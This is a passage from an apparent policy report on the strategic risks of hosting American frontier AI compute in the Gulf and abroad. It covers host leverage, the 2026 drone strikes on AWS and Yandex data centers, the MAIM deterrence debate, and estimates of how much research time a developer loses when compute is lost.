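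The comparison with Taiwan, which Brookings makes with reservations, is weakest on how long replacement would take. Taiwan is hard to replace because its engineers and suppliers have manufacturing skills that other countries have struggled to reproduce. Building a large data center requires expertise that is less rare, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that it takes about 24 months in the United States from project approval to the first running chips. Two years would still be a long time in a crisis, so Brookings is more convincing when it warns that hosts could use their position during a diplomatic dispute, and that the cost of relocation would make this leverage hard to remove.

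### The case for building in the Gulf

Soliman, a senior fellow at the Middle East Institute in Washington, disputes Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy's position. Soliman argues that demand for compute is growing too fast for sites in the United States and its traditional allies to meet alone. America's friendships with Canada or Norway are strong enough to survive if some data centers go elsewhere. Its influence in the Gulf is less secure, and could shrink if it stayed away while rivals did not. Soliman therefore wants the United States to build data centers at home, in allied countries and in the Gulf at the same time.

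On this view, mutual dependence makes the arrangement stable, because the United States needs energy and capital while the Gulf needs American chips and expertise. Soliman (2025) says in *Why the US should build data centers in Dubai and Riyadh* that both Gulf countries have already shown that they prefer American technology by working with American companies and investing in AI infrastructure in the United States. Soliman is a director of McLarty Associates, an advisory firm. The policy institute of General Catalyst, a venture capital firm, supported *From Crude to Compute*, so the argument comes from people with some commercial interest in the outcome.

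Soliman concedes one of the critics' main points, that while chips are scarce, each one that goes to the Gulf could mean one fewer for an ally. The proposed solution is for TSMC to make more chips, possibly in the Gulf itself. This would ease the shortage but weaken the argument from mutual dependence, because a host with its own advanced chip factory would need less from the United States.

Energy may limit how much AI computing the Gulf can host, and therefore the danger of depending on the region. Phillips-Robins and colleagues calculate that the Gulf states generated just over 800 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023, compared with about 4,300 in the United States. They doubt that the region can support all the data centers the world will need. It would have to add a lot of generating capacity before most American AI development could move there.

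### Who holds the leverage

The argument that Washington is the stronger party rests mainly on chips. When the agreements with the UAE and Saudi Arabia were new, only the United States could supply advanced chips in large numbers, according to Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals*. Lawfare recommended that Washington use this advantage to make Gulf governments limit their investments in Chinese AI, replace some Chinese cloud services and pay for data centers in the United States. It warned that Washington would otherwise give its leverage away.

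American control is still extensive. EnterpriseAM reports that the Gulf's AI chips are nearly all American and need American approval, and that OpenAI, Microsoft and Oracle supply much of the software. G42's permission to buy advanced chips without individual licenses expires in April 2027, and Saudi Arabia holds a license that Washington can revoke.

The UAE has also put a good deal of money within reach of American law. It has promised to build or finance data centers in the United States with at least as much capacity as those it builds at home, according to Al Majalla's *The AI alliance rewriting Washington's Gulf strategy*, as part of a plan to invest $1.4 trillion over ten years. G42's subsidiary Core42 is expanding a site in New York from 18 MW to 60 MW. If the Emirati government seized an American data center, the United States could freeze Emirati assets. But a 60 MW site would be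 poor compensation for the loss of a gigawatt, and the larger investments are mostly still promises.

Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy agreed in 2025 that Washington had more leverage, and so urged it to drive a hard bargain. They and Soliman differ mainly over what happens after the data centers are running. Soliman told EnterpriseAM in October 2026 that there was "a genuine lock-in effect" between American cloud companies and the Gulf, and doubted that a change of control in Congress would reverse American policy. Soliman meant this as evidence that the partnership was durable, but it also supports the critics, who fear that American companies will become too committed to leave.

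Companies with large investments in the Gulf would have reason to lobby Washington on their hosts' behalf. A Gulf government could then influence American policy without threatening anyone. Georgia Adamson of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, said in May 2026 that Gulf countries were trying to make themselves indispensable to AI (Bhakta, 2026). Such influence is hard to measure because it works through actions the American government chooses not to take.

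Soliman also expects the Gulf to become more independent over time, helped by open models, plentiful energy and its own capital. Washington's present advantage may therefore shrink by 2030, when many of the data centers now under construction will still be in use.

### If one side cut the other off

If a host closed its data centers to American developers, the developers would suffer first, losing computing capacity and any experiments in progress the same day. They could rent machines elsewhere at a higher price or move work to other sites within weeks, provided they had copies of their data. Building a replacement gigawatt of capacity could take about two years, though a developer already building other campuses would recover sooner.

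The host's losses would begin almost as quickly but last longer. Any Emirati owners would lose their share of the site's revenue unless they could find new users. Other foreign companies would reconsider their plans. The United States would almost certainly stop sending chips, so the host's existing equipment would fall behind at about the rate in the table above.

If Washington acted first and only stopped chip exports, the host's data centers would keep running, and at first its government would mainly face delays to its expansion plans. The damage would become serious after two or three years, as the chips aged. A chip embargo is therefore a powerful threat in a long dispute but a weak one in a month-long crisis.

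Washington could act faster by ordering American companies to stop supplying software and cloud services. According to CSIS, G42 worked with Microsoft and OpenAI to develop TAMM, the platform Abu Dhabi residents use for health care, car registration and other government services. An interruption could affect the public within hours. But American developers could also lose the use of their own data centers in the country, since the host would have little reason to keep supplying them with power.

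China could reduce the harm to the host. Lawfare notes that TAMM also relies on a cloud service from the Chinese company Tencent. The host could run Chinese open models on the American chips it already had, which would restore many ordinary AI services, though not the best ones. According to War on the Rocks, Huawei's cloud region in Riyadh gave Saudi customers a ready alternative when American cloud services involved extra reviews. CSIS considers China a viable alternative supplier of AI platforms and infrastructure for both Gulf states.

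Large numbers of new chips are harder to replace. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy wrote in 2025 that China couldn't make enough advanced AI chips for its own market. Later that year, Soliman wrote that only the United States could support gigawatt-scale projects in the Gulf, but that China might close this gap within a few years.

The Nexperia dispute is the closest thing to a real test. China's export ban disrupted car production within weeks, and the Dutch minister suspended the order soon after China eased the ban. China had a great deal of leverage in the short term because it controlled assembly and testing, and nobody else could quickly do that work. A year later, Nexperia was adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines and working with outside manufacturers, while its Chinese owner had lost most of its revenue. Nexperia makes cheap parts that millions of cars need, so the case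 may exaggerate how quickly the loss of a data center would hurt the wider economy. It still shows that a country can win concessions in the first few weeks of a dispute that damages its own companies for much longer.

A Gulf host would have the most leverage in a short crisis, when an American developer needed its capacity immediately and Washington could not wait for a chip embargo to work. The United States would have the advantage in a dispute that lasted for years, as long as China could not supply comparable chips. If China began exporting them in large numbers, the host could close an American site without giving up its own AI ambitions, and Washington would lose its main deterrent.

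## Military attack on data centers abroad

An enemy at war with the host country may only want to shut a data center down, whereas a host government that takes one over usually has reasons to keep it running. Iran, Russia and Ukraine all attacked commercial data centers in 2026. None of the targets was a frontier development site, but the attacks give some idea of what such a site could lose.

### Iran's strikes on Amazon

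In February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, which fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. On March 1, drones hit two data centers in the UAE that belong to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division. Another drone struck near an AWS site in Bahrain and damaged it. *İran, BAE ve Bahreyn'deki Amazon merkezini vurmuştu*, an article from the Iranian news agency ABNA, reports that Iran said it attacked the sites because they supported American military activity.

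The drones themselves hit fairly few machines. Centrum.cz's *Íránské drony vyřadily datová centra Amazonu* (2026) describes an internal AWS document on the worst-hit building, where the attack disabled 14 server racks and affected another five. But the cooling also failed, and water from the firefighting got into the building.

AWS at first expected to need at least a day to restore power and connections, according to The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services*. By the end of April, it expected repairs to take several more months. The closure of the Strait of Hormuz had made heavy electrical and cooling equipment slower and more expensive to deliver, and the attacks had continued. Drones disrupted the Bahrain site again on March 24, and a fire broke out at an AWS facility there around April 1.

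AWS's entire Bahrain operation went offline in April, when it lost a second group of data centers. AWS had been advising customers to move since the first failure, and most had moved by then, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon AWS unable to restore access to Bahrain* (2026). On September 15, AWS announced it could not restore data that customers had kept only in Bahrain, or only in one of its three UAE zones. It was still working on the other two zones and promised its next update on Bahrain in early 2027.

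### Why copies in the same region failed

AWS divides each region into availability zones. A zone is a group of one or more data centers with its own power, cooling and network equipment. Fast cables connect the zones, so a customer can keep copies of its data in several and switch to another if one fails. The zones in a region are typically within about 100 km of one another, according to Centrum.cz, so attacks in a single war can hit all of them.

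Suppose each of three zones has a 1% chance of destruction in a given year. If the causes are unrelated, the chance of losing all three is one in a million. Now suppose the danger comes entirely from a war, which has a 2% chance of breaking out and would give each zone a 50% chance of destruction. The risk to each zone is still 1%, but the chance of losing all three is now one in 400.

Copies in a different region were safe. Careem, a Middle Eastern transport and delivery company, moved its systems to another AWS region overnight and announced the next day that all its services were working again.

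A frontier developer could protect its models in much the same way if the site's limits on outgoing data let it keep copies in another country. Full experimental records and training data could be much larger than the model weights.

A developer that lost a gigawatt of computing capacity in Abu Dhabi would have a much harder time replacing it than Careem, which needed only a small share of another region's servers. Only two sites in the world now have more than a gigawatt of power for computing equipment, and both are already in use, so the developer would have to compete for smaller amounts of capacity in many places.

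The number of damaged machines would be a poor guide to how long the site would be out of action. *Iran threatens to "annihilate" Stargate AI data center* (Thubron, 2026) cites a Reuters estimate that the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE could hold roughly 100,000 Nvidia chips. At 72 chips per rack, 19 racks, the number affected in the AWS building, would hold 1.4% of that total, but the rest could not run without power and cooling.

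### Ukraine's strikes on Yandex

The closest thing so far to an attack on a frontier development site came between October 8 and 11, 2026, when Ukrainian drones hit three of the five data centers of Yandex, a Russian technology company. Yandex trains language models on three supercomputers. Two were at the first site hit and the third was at the last, according to Infobae's *Ucrania golpeó tres centros de datos de Yandex y desató apagones digitales* (2026). Yandex's models are well behind the frontier, and the supercomputers use old Nvidia A100 chips.

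An early report, Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026), warned that soot might have reached the electronics through cooling systems that draw in outside air, and that replacing damaged chips could take years. On October 26, Yandex announced that all three machines were unharmed and that it had moved them to safer locations, according to The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026). Yandex had an obvious interest in reassuring its customers, but even by its own account, the machines were still offline more than two weeks after the strikes.

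Yandex's cloud business recovered faster than Amazon's did in the Gulf. Its engineers opened a new zone in 13 days, a job that normally takes months, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti. Key services were back by October 23, and the company declared the emergency over as of November 19. Kommersant, another Russian newspaper, reported that the company could not recover 2.84% of its cloud customers' data because the equipment was too badly damaged and the customers had no backups on the platform.

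A backup database was little help to one start-up because it was stored in the same Yandex cloud as its main data. *Ukraine hits second major tech site, expanding range of targets inside Russia* (2026) reports that the founder could not reach the backup after the strikes and feared losing three years of work.

Yandex could move its supercomputers to surviving sites in the same country. An American developer in the Gulf would need the host's permission to remove its machines, a safe route out, and a building elsewhere with enough power to run them. The damage to Yandex and Amazon also differed, so comparing them doesn't prove that domestic sites always recover faster.

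### The threat to Stargate UAE

In early April 2026, Iran's Revolutionary Guard released a video that showed Stargate UAE as a possible target. The Guard threatened the "complete and utter annihilation" of energy and technology facilities belonging to Israel and to companies with American shareholders if the United States attacked Iran's power plants. The video zoomed in on a seemingly empty spot on a map of Abu Dhabi, then showed a night-vision view of the data center. The week before, the Guard had published a list of 18 companies it might target, including several Stargate UAE partners.

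Two people familiar with the site confirmed to Reuters that it is near Al Dhafra Air Base. The base hosts American troops and has been attacked during the war. Iran's condition had nothing to do with AI, and OpenAI and its partners could not control whether Washington met it. An American data center abroad can thus be threatened as leverage in a dispute unrelated to the work done there.

On September 11, Reuters reported that the UAE was revising its plans for the 5 GW campus. Four people familiar with the project expected a network of data centers around the country to replace the single site. Officials were also considering building some of the data centers underground and putting the most sensitive facilities, such as those for military data, inside mountains. The first phase would go ahead at its existing location with more protection against air attack.

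G42 replied that work on the campus was progressing as planned and that it kept the project's details under review for security. Both accounts could be true, because the first phase has continued and the government had not settled on a new plan for the rest. Reuters could not determine how much the changes would cost or how long they would take.

Construction at Stargate UAE continued through the autumn. An executive at a state AI company said in October that work had "never stopped" and that the first 200 MW were almost finished, according to El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial?*. ABNA has reported that the whole 5 GW project is suspended, but this is hard to reconcile with the progress on the first phase. G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-owned AI company, have announced plans to harden their sites, but neither has given details, according to EnterpriseAM's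 *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026).

Iran has continued to make threats. In October the speaker of its parliament, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, warned governments, funds and companies in the region not to give money, land or energy to AI companies that help attack Iran. On November 22 the Iranian news agency Mehr singled out Stargate UAE in an article arguing that a data center loses its protection as a civilian building if it also serves military purposes.

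The laws of war permit an attack on a building that makes an effective contribution to military action, if destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. A frontier developer with defense contracts might find it hard to show that a site had no military role, since armed forces and civilians can use the same model. But possible future use in war is a weaker justification than actual use, and an attacker would still have to weigh the harm to civilians.

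### Why data centers are hard to hide

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told EnterpriseAM that data centers are "soft targets" because they are sprawling industrial buildings that anyone can find on Google Maps. Chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, so a gigawatt cluster needs equipment to remove a gigawatt of heat, and much of that equipment has to stand outdoors. The site also needs substations and large power lines. The National reports that the whole Abu Dhabi campus could use electricity equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand.

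A break in the data cables would stop service to any customers the site could no longer reach, but a training run on a single campus could continue for a while without outside connections. Breaks in the Red Sea cables in 2024 disrupted about a quarter of internet traffic between Asia, Europe and the Middle East, according to CSIS. Nobody has established for certain who or what caused them.

### Defenses and what they cost

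| Defense | What it helps against | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Dispersal | One attack that disables everything | More sites to protect, and some loss of training efficiency |
| Building underground | Drones, debris and many missiles | Higher construction costs, and cooling equipment that must still reach the surface |
| Interceptors | Drones and missiles in flight | High cost and limited supply |
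| Jamming and nets | Drones | Little use against ballistic missiles |
| Spare equipment | A long outage after an attack | Money tied up in equipment that may never be needed |

If the UAE divided 5 GW equally among ten sites, destroying one would remove a tenth of the capacity. The sites could still train a model together over dedicated fiber, but each would need its own guards, air defenses and backup systems. A well-armed enemy could also attack several of them. Ukraine hit three Yandex sites within four days, though they are roughly 200 km or more apart, about the distance from Abu Dhabi to the mountains of Fujairah.

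An underground data center costs about 40% more to build than a conventional one, according to Kommersant figures cited in Notizie.it's *Droni ucraini colpiscono data center russi*. The chips cost the same either way, so if the building and its systems make up 20% to 30% of the cost of a gigawatt site, building underground would raise the total by 8% to 12%. That is $2.4 billion to $4.5 billion based on the two recent estimates for Stargate UAE.

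A delay could cost more than the construction. Phillips-Robins and colleagues' estimate for a 100 MW American site implies that opening a gigawatt site a year late would cost about $5.4 billion. The 40% figure may also be too low for a frontier cluster, which produces far more heat than an ordinary data center. Hendrycks and Khoja argued in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that frontier sites were too big and hot to put underground easily. An attack that destroyed the cooling equipment on the surface could make an underground cluster unusable even if its chips survived.

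Interceptors can protect surface equipment too, but they would have to stop nearly everything. If a system stopped 95% of incoming drones, there would be a 64% chance that at least one of 20 got through. Even a successful interception can cause damage. In Dubai, debris from an intercepted drone slightly damaged the front of a building that Oracle used. In a long war, the host country would also have to divide its interceptors among cities, power plants and military bases.

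Jamming equipment and nets are much cheaper. Jamming disrupts the signals some drones use to navigate, and nets can catch drones before they reach a building. But neither is much use against a ballistic missile, so a site that relied on them alone would be vulnerable to an enemy that has such missiles.

Spare cooling and electrical equipment may be better value, since it costs much less than the chips that depend on it. Amazon's experience suggests storing it in the country before a war starts. The UAE is also considering blast-resistant concrete and extra backup power for the Abu Dhabi project, according to Reuters.

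All this spending and more expensive war insurance make Gulf sites less profitable. Winter-Levy told EnterpriseAM that the economics of building in the region now look "much more challenging, or at least more uncertain". Before the war, Winter-Levy had already opposed moving the most advanced American AI there, but developers seem to share some of the concern. Tahir Gok, a data center consultant, told EnterpriseAM that the boards of several international companies had become more cautious about new investment.

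### Sabotage to stop a rival's AI project

Iran and Ukraine attacked data centers in wars that were not about AI. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that states may also attack data centers to stop a rival's progress in AI.

The argument starts from superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability at almost every mental task. A state with sole control of it might develop weapons that made nuclear deterrence useless, and a state that lost control of it could endanger everyone. Rivals would feel threatened either way and could not rely on promises of good behavior, so they would threaten to sabotage the project, first by covertly interfering with training runs and then, if necessary, by physical attack.

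If each side can disable the other's projects, neither can expect to win by racing ahead. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, by analogy with the "mutual assured destruction" of nuclear deterrence. Unlike nuclear deterrence, which relies on the threat to retaliate after an attack, MAIM relies on the threat to disable a rival's project before it succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja propose that the main trigger be fully automated AI research, in which AI systems design their successors without human involvement.

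One objection is that the threat isn't believable. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that even a believable threat might not work. A state that gave up its project would lose about as much as one whose project was sabotaged, so it might as well continue. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still slow the race, because a developer would have to spend heavily on protection.

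Critics also doubt that a state would know when to act. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* warns that a government could miss a decisive advance or mistake ordinary research for one. Mazarr expects AI to improve in many small and uneven steps, with no obvious moment that would justify an attack. He fears that both sides would end up ready to attack at the slightest provocation.

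Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a race to superintelligence would create these dangers anyway, and that deterrence has worked before without exact thresholds. For example, American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be. This is a reasonable answer to the demand for a precise line, but it doesn't solve the problem of poor intelligence, because a state could still start a war by attacking on a mistaken report.

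Moving development overseas would weaken Mazarr's first objection. If an American developer ran its most important project on one campus in Abu Dhabi, a rival would have a single target outside the United States instead of hundreds inside it. But destroying that campus would not stop frontier development if most of it stayed in the United States, so the danger of such an attack depends on how much of the leading work is abroad.

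The debate also affects whether developers should harden their sites. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that a sabotage standoff is stable only while rivals can see and damage each other's projects. Security would have to be strong enough to stop terrorists from stealing the models, but weak enough for other states to get in. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore advise against hardening that a rival could see as a drastic escalation.

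Mazarr recommends dispersing, hiding and hardening AI infrastructure so that nobody expects a first strike to succeed. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes a similar approach based on resilience. The UAE's proposed redesign follows the same principles, but its immediate purpose is to survive Iranian drones. A host under that kind of threat has good reason to protect its data centers, whatever the effect on American and Chinese deterrence.

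### Whether a foreign site is a likelier target

An attacker might expect less retaliation for hitting an American company's data center in Abu Dhabi than for hitting one in Texas. A strike in Abu Dhabi would not be an attack on American territory, and the United States could leave the response to the UAE. This could tempt a state that wanted to damage American AI without fighting the United States directly.

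The attacks on Amazon are weak evidence for this theory. Iran was already fighting the United States, so it was not trying to avoid a war. Its missiles and drones could also reach the Gulf but not the American mainland, which is a simpler explanation for its choice of targets. Russia and Ukraine have shown that states at war will attack data centers on each other's soil.

Distance from likely enemies probably matters more than whether a site is foreign. A campus in Canada would be far from both Iran and China. One in Finland would be close to Russia, but Finland belongs to NATO, so an attack would risk a much wider war. China would have to consider its trade with the Gulf before attacking a site there, and might prefer covert sabotage.

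Ukraine has made its data safer by moving it abroad. AWS holds more than 15 petabytes of data for over 60 Ukrainian organizations, according to Ars Technica reporting relayed by Infobae. Russia has attacked at least six data centers inside Ukraine, but it would have to widen the war to bomb servers in a NATO country. By contrast, an American developer moving from Texas to Abu Dhabi would be leaving a place Iran can't easily reach for one it has already attacked.

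Building abroad also lets an enemy pressure the host country, as Ghalibaf did in October. A Gulf government could decide that an American campus was not worth the danger and limit its work or ask the developer to leave. An enemy would find it much harder to persuade the United States to expel its own companies.

### Who would defend the site

The host state is primarily responsible for defending its territory. In the UAE, Emirati forces would decide how many interceptors to give a data center, although American forces at Al Dhafra might help. No treaty appears to oblige the United States to defend an American company's data center there. A developer in Canada, Norway or Finland would be protected by the NATO treaty, which treats an armed attack on one member as an attack on all. But each ally decides what help to send, and the treaty doesn't guarantee the defense of any particular building.

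The United States could still become committed in practice to defending data centers in the Gulf. Before the Iran war, CSIS warned that reliance on Gulf computing would tie Washington to the region much more closely than its official strategy acknowledged. It cited as a precedent the 2019 drone attack on two Saudi oil facilities, which disrupted nearly half of the kingdom's production. If a leading American developer did its main research in Abu Dhabi, a president would find it difficult to let Iran destroy the site.

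The developer would then benefit from Gulf energy and capital while American taxpayers paid part of the cost of protecting the site and American soldiers took on part of the risk. Before construction, the company and both governments could agree on who would supply and pay for the interceptors. Without such an agreement, Emirati commanders might have to choose during a war between protecting American research and protecting their own cities.

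## How quickly a loss becomes a strategic disadvantage

A missile strike, a seizure or a power cut would leave a developer with less compute than it had planned to use. Its researchers could keep working on the remaining machines, so the developer would take months to lose its lead. Brookings has not yet estimated how many months.

### A formula for lost computing capacity

Suppose that a developer's research speed is proportional to its development compute raised to the power *a*. If the developer loses a share *s* of that compute, research continues at (1 − *s*)^*a* of the planned speed. If it then takes *T* months to replace the capacity, it completes only *T* × (1 − *s*)^*a* months' worth of planned work in that time. The rest is the delay:

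months lost = *T* × (1 − (1 − *s*)^*a*)

When *a* is 1, losing half the compute halves the speed of research. When *a* is 0.5, the developer keeps about 71% of its speed, perhaps because it can cancel its least promising experiments first.

Suppose a developer loses an overseas site that holds 40% of its development compute, and needs 16 months to replace that compute. That is longer than renting scattered capacity would take, but shorter than the two years or so needed to build a large new site. If *a* is 1, the developer does 9.6 months of work in 16 months and loses 6.4. If *a* is 0.5, it works at 77% of its planned speed and loses about 3.6 months.

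| Share of development compute lost | Months lost if *a* = 1 | Months lost if *a* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 20% | 3.2 | 1.7 |
| 40% | 6.4 | 3.6 |
| 60% | 9.6 | 5.9 |
| 80% | 12.8 | 8.8 |

There is no good measurement of *a*, but comparing developers with large and small compute budgets gives a hint. Epoch AI calculates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax combined. If research speed were proportional to compute and nothing else mattered, those two companies would fall most of a year further behind every year. Yet the best Chinese models are only months behind. In July 2026 the Chinese startup Moonshot, which has about 300 employees, released Kimi K3 days after the research firm SemiAnalysis had said Chinese labs had too little compute to reach the frontier. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported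 that early assessments rated K3 equal to Anthropic's Opus 4.8 but below the best American models.

This suggests that *a* is less than 1, but a company that is behind can learn from published research and leading models' answers. A leading developer that lost a site would have less to copy, so its *a* could be higher than the Chinese experience implies.

The formula also assumes that no capacity returns until month *T*, when all of it does. If the replacement chips arrived at a steady rate over the 16 months, the loss in the example would fall to 3.2 months with *a* at 1, and 1.7 with *a* at 0.5. Growth at other sites would also reduce the loss. If the developer had planned to triple its total compute every year, a site of fixed size that held 40% of the total at first would have held only 9% after 16 months. In that case, the loss would be 3.4 months with *a* at 1, and 1.8 with *a* at 0.5.

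However, the formula treats all compute as interchangeable. If the lost site was the only one large enough for the next training run, the developer would have to postpone the run, shrink it or split it among smaller sites. That could delay its next major model by longer than the table implies, even if its experiments continued almost as before.

### Reducing the loss

A developer can reduce *s* by keeping spare capacity before a loss and by moving chips from serving to development after one. Faster replacement reduces *T*. The table applies these measures to the example of a 40% loss.

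| Response | Months lost if *a* = 1 | Months lost if *a* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.4 | 3.6 |
| Spare capacity equal to 10% of development compute | 4.8 | 2.6 |
| Serving capacity equal to 20% of development compute moved to research | 3.2 | 1.7 |
| Both | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Replacement in 8 months, with no other response | 3.2 | 1.8 |

Moving chips from serving is the quickest of these options, but it costs revenue. If a developer lost a one-gigawatt site and replaced half of that capacity with serving chips, it would give up almost $16 billion over 16 months, based on the earlier estimate of nearly $2 billion a month per gigawatt. It would also have to turn away customers, who might not come back. Still, a developer with a large serving business can recover much faster than a research company with few customers, if its serving chips are suitable for training and are not in the same country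 as the lost site.

Keeping copies of data elsewhere prevents a further delay, though it doesn't change *s* or *T*. If a data center were lost on day 90 of a training run and held the only checkpoints, the developer would need 90 days on an equally large cluster to get back to the same point, or about 180 days on one half the size.

### Theft and tampering

Theft shortens a lead in a different way, by moving the rival forward without setting back the owner's research. A thief that obtained the weights of the best model could match it at once. If the thief was five months behind and both sides were improving at the same pace, its own researchers would have reached that level five months later anyway. The theft would therefore save it at most five months, unless the stolen model also sped up its research.

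Stolen model weights might well help a company train its later models. Chinese developers have tried to obtain training data from American models by distillation. Anthropic linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models to suspected campaigns of this kind, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. A company that had the weights could generate as many answers as its chips allowed, without the risk of having its account blocked. Stolen research secrets could also speed up the development of its later models.

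The thief would still need compute. Moonshot advises customers who host Kimi K3, a model it built itself, to connect at least 64 server chips, and within 48 hours of the launch it stopped accepting new subscriptions because it had run short of chips, according to Asianet Newsable's *China's Moonshot Reportedly Seeks Access To More NVDA Blackwell Chips*. A shortage like that would prevent a thief from serving a stolen model to millions of people, but it would hinder an intelligence service much less if the service wanted to run a few copies for hacking.

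Tampering starts to set a developer back before the developer knows about it. Suppose that someone alters a model in January, the developer discovers it four months later, and redoing the work takes another four months. In September, the developer reaches the point it thought it had reached in May. Its lead has shrunk by four months, plus any time it spent investigating before it could restart. If the developer also has to stop using the suspect site and loses 40% of its compute as a result, redoing the four months of work takes 5.2 months with *a* at 0.5 and 6.7 months with *a* at 1. Better integrity checks would reduce the delay mainly by shortening the time before discovery.

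### How long the lead is

Public measurements of the American lead mostly compare closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's service, with open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so the gap between closed and open-weight models is a reasonable though imperfect measure of the gap between the United States and China.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked up when a publicly available closed model had first matched each open-weight model's score on a combined index of benchmarks. On December 3, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap had been 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on November 4, and it grew by a day each day because no better open-weight model appeared. The size of the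 gap therefore depends partly on when in the release cycle it is measured. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

Epoch AI, using its own index, finds an average gap of four months since January 2026. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, and found its overall abilities similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025.

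Estimates of the lag in cybersecurity are mostly longer. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for earlier open-weight models. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) put the later GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on an Epoch AI index.

| Source | Ability | Model tested | Time behind the closed frontier |
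|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General | Best open-weight models of 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| AISI | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The 40% loss in the example would use up most or all of a lead this size. If the rival kept its pace, a three-month lead would disappear after 7.5 months with *a* at 1, or after about 13 months with *a* at 0.5. A six-month lead would last 15 months with *a* at 1. With *a* at 0.5, the developer would replace the lost capacity before the lead was gone and keep about 2.4 months of it.

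A country's lead is more resilient than a company's. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reports a benchmark index on which Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 47, with OpenAI, Google and Meta in between. If Anthropic lost a large site, the United States would still be ahead of China by the next American company's margin.

All these comparisons leave out unreleased models. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private. OpenAI has published a measurement of an internal model, and the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out a further gap between that model and GPT-6.2, the newest released model in the comparison. Chinese developers may also be holding back models, though with less compute they probably have fewer. The true lead could therefore be longer or shorter than the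 public one by an unknown number of months.

### Months are worth more when progress is faster

The internal measurement came from log-perplexity data that OpenAI released in November 2026. Log-perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, so lower is better. Cotra and Denain (2026) analyzed the data for METR, which evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They calculate that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, roughly seven times as fast.

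At the newer rate, three months bring as much improvement as 21 months did before. A three-month delay could therefore leave a developer much further behind in ability now than it would have in 2024.

Progress as a whole may not have sped up this much. The data covers only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. As thezvi notes, it shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart, though OpenAI greatly improved its models in that time by other means. Two broader indexes of ability don't show the same break in trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). To explain the discrepancy, METR hypothesizes that models differ in how well they use longer answers.

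The acceleration may also be temporary. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of accumulated research and unused compute all at once. This fits OpenAI's own account. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that the company attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only partly to automation. If this explanation is right, the pace should slow once OpenAI has used up its backlog.

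### Chinese developers and rented compute

Chinese AI companies are the best real-world test of the formula because they are already losing access to data centers abroad. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of AI chips after the United States restricted chip exports to China. An October 2023 rule banned exporting chips to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but didn't expressly address whether the ban covered renting out the chips' computing power.

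Techzine, citing a Financial Times report, says that more Chinese developers moved training abroad after April 2025, when Washington tightened its restrictions on Nvidia's H20 chip. Alibaba and ByteDance rented from non-Chinese operators in Southeast Asia, but DeepSeek could still train at home because it had stockpiled Nvidia chips before the bans.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that administers export controls, closed the gap on November 19, 2026. Under the new rule, anyone who supplies advanced American AI chips needs a license if they know a data center will use the chips to provide large amounts of compute to a company based in China, Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule adds up the compute at linked data centers, so an operator can't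 avoid it by dividing a customer's work among several buildings.

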